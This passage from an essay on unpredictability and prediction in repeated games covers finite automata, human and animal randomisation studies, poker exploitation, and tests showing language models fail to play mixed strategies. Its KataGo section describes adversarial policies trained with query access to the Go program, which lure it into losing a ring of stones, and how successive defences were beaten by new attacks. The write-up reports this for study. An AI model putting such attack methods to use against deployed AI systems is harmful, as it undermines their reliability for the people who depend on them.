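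**Influencing the source.** If Alice loads Bob's coin so that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, she can win an average of 0.2 pennies a round. If Bob knows the bias, he can use randomness extraction, which Valizadeh and Gohari use to turn many imperfect draws into a smaller number of nearly fair ones. The loaded coin still has 0.97 bits of entropy per toss, so over a long match extraction would reduce Bob's average loss to about 0.03 pennies a round. If Alice can decide how each toss lands, extraction can't help Bob, because the tosses have no entropy.

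### Measuring capacity by memory

The theorems so far limit a player's random bits or running time. Economists have more often limited memory, by treating each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine's current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. A player who alternates between heads and tails needs two states.

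If Alice knows Bob's *k*-state automaton completely, she can beat it with a copy that also has *k* states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes a well-known result that *k*<sup>2</sup> states are enough if she knows everything except the state it starts in. She starts with a copy for one possible starting state and switches to a copy for another when she loses.

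Alice's task is much harder if Bob picks his automaton at random from all those with *k* states. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), Ben-Porath studies zero-sum games in which both players choose automata. As both automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches that of a single round, even if the size of one is polynomial in the size of the other. In matching pennies, for example, Alice has almost no advantage with *k*<sup>5</sup> states against Bob's *k* when *k* is large.

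Alice needs about 2<sup>*k*</sup> states to predict Bob almost perfectly. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, report that with more than 2.001<sup>*k*</sup> states, her average winnings approach the full penny a round as *k* grows. They prove that her winnings don't jump suddenly at 2<sup>*k*</sup> states, because she already wins nearly as much with about 1.999<sup>*k*</sup>. They leave open how well she can predict him with a much smaller exponential number of states.

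Makarov proves a similar result for an Alice who has to win all but a finite number of rounds. Some automaton with 2<sup>*k*</sup> times a polynomial in *k* states does this against every *k*-state opponent, and no automaton with substantially fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> states can. The lower bound holds because Bob can use his *k* states to repeat any sequence of *k* moves forever. There are about 2<sup>*k*</sup>/*k* such cycles, not counting those that repeat a shorter pattern and treating cycles that differ only in their starting point as the same. Alice's automaton needs a separate loop of at least *k* states to match each one, so it needs about 2<sup>*k*</sup> states in all.

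This exponential gap is smaller than it sounds. An automaton's state is everything it remembers, so a machine with *k* bits of memory has 2<sup>*k*</sup> states. Against a Bob with 1,000 states, Alice needs a little over 1,000 bits of memory, far less than an ordinary computer has. But the state count doesn't include the size of her program, its running time, or the number of rounds she loses before she starts to win. Neyman and Spencer say they have not measured the last of these.

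By Makarov's count, there are *k*<sup>2*k*+1</sup>2<sup>*k*</sup> automata with *k* states, or about 2<sup>1,435</sup> for *k* = 100. If Alice has unlimited memory and computing power, the halving argument shows that she can predict any of these 100-state automata with at most 1,435 errors. Choosing an automaton at random, like choosing a seed, therefore protects Bob only if the match is short or Alice's memory or computing power is limited.

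In *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies*, Hu (2014) represents each player's computational capacity by an oracle the player can consult. If one player's oracle is sufficiently more complex than the other's, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the more complex oracle fully exploits the other.

The online forum post *more on predicting agents* suggests a simpler measure, the range of rules a predictor can represent. In its example, Bob acts according to a polynomial of degree *k*, and Alice can model him with polynomials of degree *j*. According to the post, Alice can in principle predict Bob perfectly if *j* is greater than *k*, but will usually make mistakes if *j* is smaller. Equal degrees are also enough, because *k* + 1 exact observations determine a polynomial of degree *k*.

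Alice needs a much smaller advantage here than with automata, partly because she can learn a great deal about Bob's rule from each exact value of a polynomial, but at most one bit from a coin showing heads or tails. Bob would be much safer if Alice could see only whether each value was positive or negative.

The post compares agents' intelligence by their ability to predict each other. A commenter objects that, by this standard, nothing is more intelligent than a true random number generator. The post also suggests that an agent might change its goals to become harder to predict. Another commenter replies that this is unnecessary because an agent can randomise while keeping its goals fixed. The commenter adds that an agent without true randomness can use its computing power to generate pseudorandom numbers that its rivals would find hard to compute.

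## Opponents that learn from past play

A rival that can't read an agent's program or search through its possible seeds may still have a record of the agent's past moves. Suppose Alice has watched Bob play many rounds of matching pennies and knows nothing else about him. If his choices follow a pattern, she can use the record to predict the next one.

### Predicting from a record

Alice can predict Bob in three steps:

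1. She decides which recent events to take into account, such as Bob's last move, or his last two moves and whether they won. These events are the context.
2. She finds every earlier round with the same context as the present one and counts how often Bob went on to show heads.
3. She shows the side he chose more often, which is her best response if he keeps to the pattern.

In the simplest version, she uses no context and just counts Bob's heads and tails. This fails if he alternates between them, but she can then beat him nearly every round by taking his last move into account. Programmers call this second method a Markov predictor.

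If Bob shows heads with probability *p* and Alice has seen *n* independent rounds, her estimate of *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is largest at *p* = ½. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so to be within five percentage points she needs

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}} \;\le\; 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 400$$

She needs that many rounds for each context. Tracking Bob's last two moves gives her four contexts, so she needs at least 1,600 rounds. Adding her own last two moves raises this to sixteen contexts and at least 6,400 rounds. A predictor that can recognise more complicated patterns therefore learns more slowly.

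Alice can profit before her estimate is this good, because she only has to know which side Bob favours. The table shows roughly how many rounds she must watch to have a 95 per cent chance of identifying that side, and what she then earns.

| Bob's chance of showing his favourite side | Rounds Alice must watch | Her average gain per round (pennies) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 0.2 |
| 55% | 270 | 0.1 |
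| 51% | 6,800 | 0.02 |

These figures assume that Bob's odds stay the same. If he shows heads 60 per cent of the time for 200 rounds and 40 per cent for the next 200, about half of all 400 rounds will be heads, as with a fair coin. Alice can ignore old rounds, but an estimate from only the last 100 may be off by ten percentage points. The best number of rounds to use depends on how quickly Bob changes, which she also has to guess.

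Once Alice starts winning, Bob may change how he plays, because he now has a reason to look for the habit that makes him predictable. He could also fake a habit by showing heads through fifty low-stakes rounds, then switching to tails when the stakes rise. More data doesn't protect Alice from this, because the earlier rounds were never a fair sample of the later ones.

### How predictable people are

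In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies against people, a simpler version of one that his colleague David Hagelbarger had built. Shannon's machine distinguished eight contexts, based on whether the player had won or lost the round before last, whether he then repeated or changed his move, and whether he won or lost the last round. For each context, it stored whether the player had repeated or changed his move the last two times that context arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

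Hagelbarger's machine won about 53 per cent of nearly ten thousand rounds against visitors and colleagues. This is a small edge, but luck alone would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

Someone who knew the design of Shannon's machine could win three rounds in four. When the two actions stored for a context agree, the player does the opposite and is certain to win. The stored actions then differ, so the next time that context comes up, the machine guesses at random and the player wins half the time. In that round the player repeats the more recent one, which makes the stored actions agree again. This requires keeping track of all sixteen stored actions, which is difficult for a person but easy for a program.

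In an experiment Barry O'Neill published in 1987, 25 pairs of people each played 105 rounds of a card game for small sums of money. Each player had an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and put down one card in each round. The first player won if both cards were jokers or if they were two different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent, and the first player wins 40 per cent of the rounds.

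The first players won about 41 per cent of the rounds. They chose the joker about 36 per cent of the time, and their opponents about 43 per cent. O'Neill took these results as support for the minimax theory.

James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and disagreed. The overall win rate is a weak test, since the first player would win 43.75 per cent of rounds even if both players chose all four cards equally often. Brown and Rosenthal found that many players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. People also changed cards too often, probably because repeating a card doesn't feel random. A predictor that tracked recent moves could have exploited these habits even against a player who chose each card in the right overall proportion.

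Professional athletes have more practice and much more at stake. To test whether a player mixes correctly, economists usually check whether he does equally well with each option, because otherwise he should use the better one more often. They also check whether each choice is independent of the ones before it.

*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Mark Walker and John Wooders, 2001) applied both tests to serves in ten important men's tennis matches. It made 40 comparisons, one for each server and side of the court in each match. Success rates for serves to the left and to the right differed significantly in only one comparison, when about two would be expected by chance. But this first test could have missed large mistakes, because with seventy or eighty points in a comparison, a gap of twenty percentage points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The second test showed that servers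 changed direction too often for random play, though less so than people in laboratory experiments.

Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later studied nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Success rates were very close to what the theory predicts for men and somewhat less close for women, and higher-ranked players followed the theory more closely. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong, however, rejects the claim that all serving strategies do equally well. It accounts for how each serve affects the rest of the service game, and calculates that most of the elite servers it covers could win significantly more often by serving differently.

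Penalty kicks in football are closer to matching pennies, because the goalkeeper usually has to dive before he can see where the ball is going. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose (2002) studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues and could not reject equilibrium play. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, used 1,417 kicks from several countries. The table shows how often the kicker scored. A kicker's natural side is the one he finds easier to shoot towards, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right.

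| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to his natural side** | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| **Kicker shoots to the other side** | 95.0% | 58.3% |

At the equilibrium implied by these rates, kickers shoot to their natural side 61.5 per cent of the time and goalkeepers dive there 58.0 per cent. The actual figures were 60.0 and 57.7 per cent. Palacios-Huerta also found that individual players scored about equally often on both sides and that their choices showed no pattern over time. He later extended the data to 9,017 kicks and reached similar conclusions.

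The skill may not carry over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in the laboratory, including in O'Neill's card game. Wooders reanalysed their data in 2010 and found that the footballers changed how often they played each card between the first and second halves of the experiment. A footballer who had used a card too often in the first half tended to use it too little in the second, as if correcting the total. A rival that noticed this could have predicted which cards a footballer would favour in the second half. Students in the same experiment followed the theory more closely.

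Penalties may also be easier to randomise because a player takes them days or weeks apart, often against different goalkeepers. An AI agent that plays thousands of rounds against the same rival is less likely to hide a habit.

### Animals that face a predictor

Experimenters can control the strength of an animal's opponent. In a 2004 study by Daeyeol Lee and colleagues, monkeys played matching pennies against a computer by looking at one of two targets. When the computer chose at random, the monkeys chose mostly one target, which did not reduce their rewards. When it began to look for patterns in their past choices, they used both targets about equally often, but tended to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward and to change one that hadn't. Once the computer also used their reward history, their choices became much closer to random.

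Dougal Tervo and colleagues (2014) gave rats a similar task in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. A rat chose between two ports and was rewarded for picking the one that a computer had not predicted. Against weaker predictors, the rats used the results of earlier rounds to work out what the computer would expect, and they won more often than they would have by choosing randomly. Against the strongest predictor this stopped working, and the rats switched to choices that did not depend on past results.

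Scriven's avoider must also choose between defying a prediction and acting at random. The rats seem to have learned by trial and error when they could no longer work out the prediction.

Tervo and colleagues also found a brain mechanism for the switch. When rats choose at random, the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps animals learn from the results of their actions, is less engaged than usual. The researchers could move rats between the two ways of choosing by changing the signals this region receives from the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. This suggests that learners don't choose at random by default, and that doing so involves suppressing a habit of learning from experience.

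Prey animals also use unpredictable movement. Paolo Domenici and colleagues reported in 2008 that cockroaches startled by a puff of air run off in one of several preferred directions, at about 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from the threat. A predator can't tell which of these a cockroach will choose, but none of them leads towards the predator. The submarine likewise does best by never covering the centre square.

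Experiments with predators suggest unpredictability helps less than one might expect. Andrew Szopa-Comley and Christos Ioannou (2022) had fish hunt robotic prey that fled in the same direction every time or in varying directions. The fish learned to adjust their approach speed when the prey was predictable. When it was unpredictable, they approached at an intermediate speed and accelerated more during the chase. They took about as long to catch both kinds. In a 2018 experiment by Graham Richardson and colleagues, people tried to keep a target on virtual prey. Complicated paths made this harder, but there was little evidence that less predictable rules of movement did so in themselves. Hiding a choice helps only if the rival can't make up for it afterwards, and a fast predator often can, unlike a player of matching pennies.

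### A superhuman Go program and its weaker opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. As in chess, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomize its moves. KataGo is a freely available Go program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better with more search, which programmers measure in "visits" per move.

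Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed, so only the adversary learned from the games between them. The adversary had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-taught program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies.

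The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. It trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the protected version produced a new adversary that exploited a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against an unprotected KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation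 as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. By the earlier estimate, its loss carries at least 6.6 bits of surprise.

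The adversary needed a copy of its opponent to find the weakness, but a person could then exploit that weakness without a copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

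The developers responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits using a variation of the same trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after much more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final network beat every earlier adversary but lost to new ones. The table gives results for networks defended in these two ways, including two figures from the online summaries *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

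| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 | KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 | New version of the ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on trap positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
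| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended network. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular versions of the trap, although people can easily see that the various rings are all the same trap.

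The remaining repair was to use a different type of neural network. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable all used convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbouring areas of the board and combine the results. The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original ring attack worked against it too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents that judge positions the same way may never learn that this judgement is wrong.

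Around August 2026, KataGo gained its own transformer network. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes the network as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. The earlier transformer result gives little reason to think that a change of design alone has removed the weakness, and a defence that stops the old adversaries may still fail against an adversary trained on the new network. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with.

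In July 2026 a human also beat KataGo in a public match. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, studied the program for months and won two games out of three with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. He said KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when behind.

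The match is weaker evidence than the attacks for what studying an opponent can achieve. In the last game, Shin's head start was worth about 18.5 points by KataGo-style analysis, which put his chance of winning at 99 per cent before he had played a move. He won by 11.5 points, mostly by protecting his territory and avoiding fights, so KataGo outplayed him by about seven points. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on the same terms.

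The attacks show that a weaker agent can surprise and beat a much stronger one that it has studied. The weaker agent focuses entirely on beating that one opponent, which has learned to play well in general. It also benefits because KataGo doesn't learn between games, so a trick that works once will work again. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably look out for it in the next game.

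Hidden randomness would be a poor defence here. If KataGo chose at random among the moves it rated highly, it would still mistakenly evaluate the ring as safe. The adversary exploits that error, and the record is useful because it shows where the error is.

### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

A player who exploits an opponent's habit becomes exploitable in turn. If Bob throws rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, Alice can earn an average of 0.1 points a round by always throwing paper, but she risks losing a full point a round if Bob switches to always throwing scissors.

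Alice can choose something in between. If she uses the equal mix for 70 per cent of the rounds and throws paper in the rest, she earns 0.03 a round and risks losing up to 0.3. A better option is to keep rock at one third and move 15 percentage points from scissors to paper, which also earns 0.03 a round but risks losing only up to 0.15. No other change to the equal mix gives her a better ratio of gain to risk against this opponent, but she still risks five times what she hopes to gain.

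In 2007, the poker researchers Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a general method for such compromises, the "restricted Nash response". The player solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise do anything. At *p* = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is the best response to the model. In poker, a player can often become much less exploitable by giving up a little of the possible gain. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is the equal mix unless *p* is above 5/6.

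*Safe Opponent Exploitation*, by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, shows that a player can exploit an opponent without risking the guaranteed average payoff only in games where the opponent can make "gifts". A gift is an action that earns the opponent less than the equilibrium payoff against an equilibrium strategy. To exploit the opponent, the player can risk up to the total expected value of the gifts received so far. Money won by luck doesn't count, because a player who risked it could end up below the guarantee on average.

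Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have no gifts, because every action does equally well against the equilibrium mix. Alice therefore can't exploit Bob's habits in these games without some risk.

The submarine game does have gifts. A bomb on the centre always misses a submarine that chooses equally among its eight edge positions, so it is a gift of a quarter of a hit. Suppose the bomber sometimes aims at the centre and otherwise always aims at the same corner. The submarine could then choose equally among the six edge positions that avoid this corner, and the bomber would miss every time if it kept to its habit. If the bomber changed its habit, it could raise its chance of a hit from 1/4 to 1/3, an increase of 1/12. One gift therefore offsets three rounds of this added risk.

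Many programs that play repeated rock-paper-scissors take the risk because it helps them beat weak opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs. In each of 20 rounds, their system computed an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far and prompted the model to write a new program that would beat it. They tested the resulting programs in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 older programs written by people, mostly for two international competitions. Some of these older programs always throw rock, some count frequencies, and others use Markov predictors. The two competition winners run many predictors at once and follow whichever is doing best.

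The table shows each player's average result in points per match, and its average loss to the opponent it did worst against.

| Player | Average result | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs improved by AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly changes programs and keeps the best | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Programs the model revised when they lost | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Programs written without information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
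| Contextual regret minimiser (a learning algorithm trained by self-play) | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| Q-learning (a simpler learning algorithm) | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| Neural networks trained against a growing set of opponents | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The programs written without information about opponents did well on average, but one opponent took more than 600 points from them in 1,000 throws. Q-learning was hard to exploit but took advantage of almost no opponents. Some players could improve on both measures without a trade-off. The revised programs, for example, earned slightly less than the regret minimiser and lost more in their worst match. The second column understates the danger because it covers only 43 opponents, none of which had studied these players in advance.

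The language model's best single program averaged 238.3 points. It runs 32 predictors at once and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score, so doubling a predictor's score multiplies its weight by 32. It also checks which predictor is currently doing best, guesses from this how the opponent is predicting its moves, and counters the move the opponent is likely to make. A rival with the program's code could copy this reasoning and stay a step ahead, as Shannon's human player could against a much simpler machine.

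The same paper includes a small version of poker with six cards, played for 100 hands. An equilibrium strategy averaged 39.8 points against three test opponents and never lost on average to any of them. The programs from AlphaEvolve averaged 49.3 but lost 4.4 points to the equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent that always called, they won 110.3 points, compared with 62.1 for the equilibrium strategy. The best program estimates how often its opponent folds, then stops bluffing if the opponent never folds and bluffs constantly if the opponent always folds. An opponent could exploit this by folding often in small pots and then calling a large bluff.

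Modelling an opponent may also bring no gain, even when nobody exploits it. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied a game in which two agents race to collect food on a grid and see only the squares near them. They compared two learning agents, only one of which had a model that predicted where its opponent was heading. Against a food-collecting opponent that neither had met in training, the agent with the model had an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 items of food. When both agents had trained well, this advantage disappeared against an opponent that could see everything and followed them, because that opponent's destination depended on the agent's own movements. The advantage also disappeared when food was plentiful.

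Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the predictions during play. On the map with plenty of food, the agent trained with the model kept its advantage in reliability, so that advantage must have come from steadier training. On the map where food was scarce, the agent depended more on the predictions when it could see less.

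## How well language models randomise against an opponent

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Hennes and colleagues, a language model wrote the programs that played. In many AI agents, the language model chooses each move itself. If such an agent sets prices or plans patrols, a rival can record its choices. The agent is then safe only if those choices follow the right odds and form no pattern.

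### Why sampling words at random is not enough

The software that runs a language model already draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. If Bob is a language model that answers only "heads" or "tails", his mixed strategy is the pair of probabilities he gives to those two words. These probabilities come from his training and the wording of the prompt, and nothing in the process brings them close to the equilibrium odds.

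Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, may change very little. The model gives each word a score, and if the two scores differ by *g*, the software draws the lower-scoring word at temperature *T* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g/T}}$$

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found gaps of more than 14 between two words' scores in some tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With a gap of 14, the lower-scoring word comes up about once in 1.2 million answers at a temperature of 1, and about once in 1,100 at a temperature of 2, the highest the software accepts. With that gap, Bob would need a temperature of about 17 to split his answers 70–30.

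Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the reasoning usually settles on one action before the software draws the final word. If Bob's last line of reasoning concludes that heads is better, he is almost certain to answer "heads". Chance also affects the wording of his reasoning, but if a hundred differently worded arguments reach the same conclusion, Alice can still predict his move.

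### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

The fullest test of this is *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) by the economist Joshua Foster, who is not the Foster of Foster and Young. It uses a version of matching pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play in 2001. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. The table gives their prizes as multiples of a base prize, with Row's first.

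| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set *k*, Row's prize for matching on Top, to 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column expects 2 − *p* from Left and 1 + *p* from Right, which are equal only at *p* = ½, whatever *k* is. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects 1 + (*k* − 1)*q* from Top and 2 − *q* from Bottom, which are equal at *q* = 1/*k*. So as *k* rises, Row should keep choosing Top and Bottom with equal probability, and Column should play Left less often: 50 per cent of the time at *k* = 2, 25 per cent at *k* = 4 and 12.5 per cent at *k* = 8.

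This is hard to accept at first, because a bigger prize seems a good reason to play Top. But if Row played Top for that reason, Column could play Right every time and collect 2. Even so, 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's Row players chose Top at *k* = 8.

Foster tested three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed what both players would earn in each case. It didn't mention equilibrium or randomising. The actions were labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, and Foster wrote twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters and their order. Each downloadable model answered every version 40 times and each commercial model 10 times, always in a new conversation. Foster repeated all this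 with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, though nobody received any money. The size of the base prize made little difference.

When the models reasoned before answering, all six played Top at least 95 per cent of the time at *k* = 8. At *k* = 4, five of them played it more than 97 per cent of the time, and Gemini 64 per cent. They responded to their own prize, as people do, although in equilibrium only the opponent's prizes should affect how often a player chooses each move.

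The models differed more as Column. At *k* = 8, Gemma played Left 15 per cent of the time and Haiku 17 per cent, both fairly close to the equilibrium. Luna played it 23 per cent of the time, Qwen 2 per cent, and Gemini never. Nemotron played Left 47 per cent of the time because it nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first.

The order of the list mattered even more at *k* = 2, where neither action has any advantage. Gemma, as Row, chose the first action on the list in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96 per cent of the time. Since half of the prompts listed Top first, each model chose Top about 50 per cent of the time overall. Gemma's choices would look random from this total alone, but a rival who also knew the order of the list could predict every one of them.

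Foster also had the three downloadable models answer immediately, without reasoning. Their choices then varied more, but not usefully. Qwen chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Higher temperatures moved the choices towards fifty-fifty even where that was wrong. Gemma's share of Left at *k* = 8 rose from 28 to 32 per cent, further from the correct 12.5. At a temperature of 1.5, about 15 per cent of Qwen's answers were unusable.

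### Working out the equilibrium and not playing it

The models fail to randomise despite being familiar with mixed strategies. Foster read a sample of 68 replies, including 16 from Gemma, 12 from Qwen and 20 from Haiku as Column. All 48 of these worked on the equilibrium odds and then gave a reason for choosing a single action, though three of Haiku's got its own odds wrong or left them unfinished. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

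As Column, the models often chose Right on the grounds that the equilibrium gives it more weight, but following that reasoning would mean playing Right every time instead of 75 or 87.5 per cent of the time. Gemma and Haiku sometimes chose Left, reasoning that both actions earned the same and Left gave the two players more in total.

This is somewhat logical, because a player loses nothing by choosing either action if the opponent plays the equilibrium. The models treat the actions as tied and use something else to choose between them, but a rival who can guess that tie-breaker can predict the choice. The prompt described one game against a stranger and did not suggest that anyone might be trying to predict the models' choices.

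Gemini made predictions in its two roles that can't both be true. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the big prize, so it always chose Right. But Row does better with Bottom against a Column who always plays Right. At *k* = 4 with the $100 base prize, 42 per cent of Gemini's Row replies named Goeree or Holt, so its knowledge of the original experiment may have influenced its play.

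Language models can try to outguess an opponent instead of randomising. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told several models to act as the head of a startup that must sell either a luxury or an affordable product. A larger company wants to drive the startup out of business and chooses at the same time. If both choose the same product, the startup earns nothing. Otherwise it earns $10 million from luxury or $15 million from affordable. The startup can guarantee an average of $6 million by choosing luxury with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead reasoned that the larger company would expect it to go for the $15 million and would block that, so it chose luxury. A rival who ran the same model first would see this and also choose luxury, leaving the startup with nothing.

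*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025) tests whether models recognise when they should randomise. Each player has seven horses of different speeds. In every round, both players secretly pick a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster horse wins a point. Picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each move, the software privately suggested a random horse to each model, which could follow or ignore the suggestion.

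Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent. The weaker models mostly ignored the random horse suggestions, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. One of them, Doubao 1.5 Pro, always used its fastest horse early. The stronger models followed the suggestions more often when told about the equilibrium, especially against each other. Against weaker opponents, they tended to play fixed strategies that exploited the opponents' habits. That can be a sensible choice, so a model that ignores the suggestions may still see the value of randomising.

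### Following odds that someone else has chosen

In a second task, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability, and the other letter the rest of the time. The task used nine probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, the models almost always chose the more likely letter after reasoning, even if told to choose it only two times in three. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini did so every time, while Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

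Reasoning raised Qwen's average error in matching the stated probabilities from 9 percentage points, when it answered at once, to 18. Gemma's average error stayed at about 18 points, and Nemotron's fell from 30 to 19. By Foster's keyword count, most of Gemma's and Nemotron's replies described an imaginary coin, die or random number and stated how it came out. The final answer was still almost always the more likely letter, so these imaginary draws did not randomise the choice as real ones would have.

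Yang and Zhang had already found the same pattern in eight other models. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45 per cent and "0" otherwise, it answered "1" only twice in 100 tries. The share of ones stayed near zero until the stated probability reached 50 per cent, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Raising the temperature to its maximum made no real difference. Gemini also preferred some words to others. It chose "sun" over "moon" when both had a probability of 50 per cent, but never when "sun" had a probability of 49 per cent, so a tiny difference in the stated odds outweighed even a strong preference for a word.

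Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could state the odds it was given but failed to follow them. When told to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it chose A in all 200 tries. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked it to write down the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. An agent could therefore have the model write down its odds and use an ordinary program to make the random draw, though this helps only if the odds are right.

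### What happens when models see their past choices

A model that starts every decision in a new conversation can't tell whether it has chosen heads too often. In another test, Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a list of its earlier choices in the prompt. When the stated odds were fifty-fifty, five of the six models then chose each letter about half the time. But they did this by alternating, and changed letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. In matching pennies, Alice could win between 0.6 and 0.98 pennies a round from such a player just by expecting a switch every time. (The sixth model, Nemotron, stuck with one letter more often.)

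The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do this in only about 12. When the stated probability of a letter was one third, Gemma chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do this in about 12. It seems to have treated the probability as a quota. Once it has filled the quota, a rival can predict every remaining choice. People in O'Neill's card game also changed cards too often, but most of these models were far more regular.

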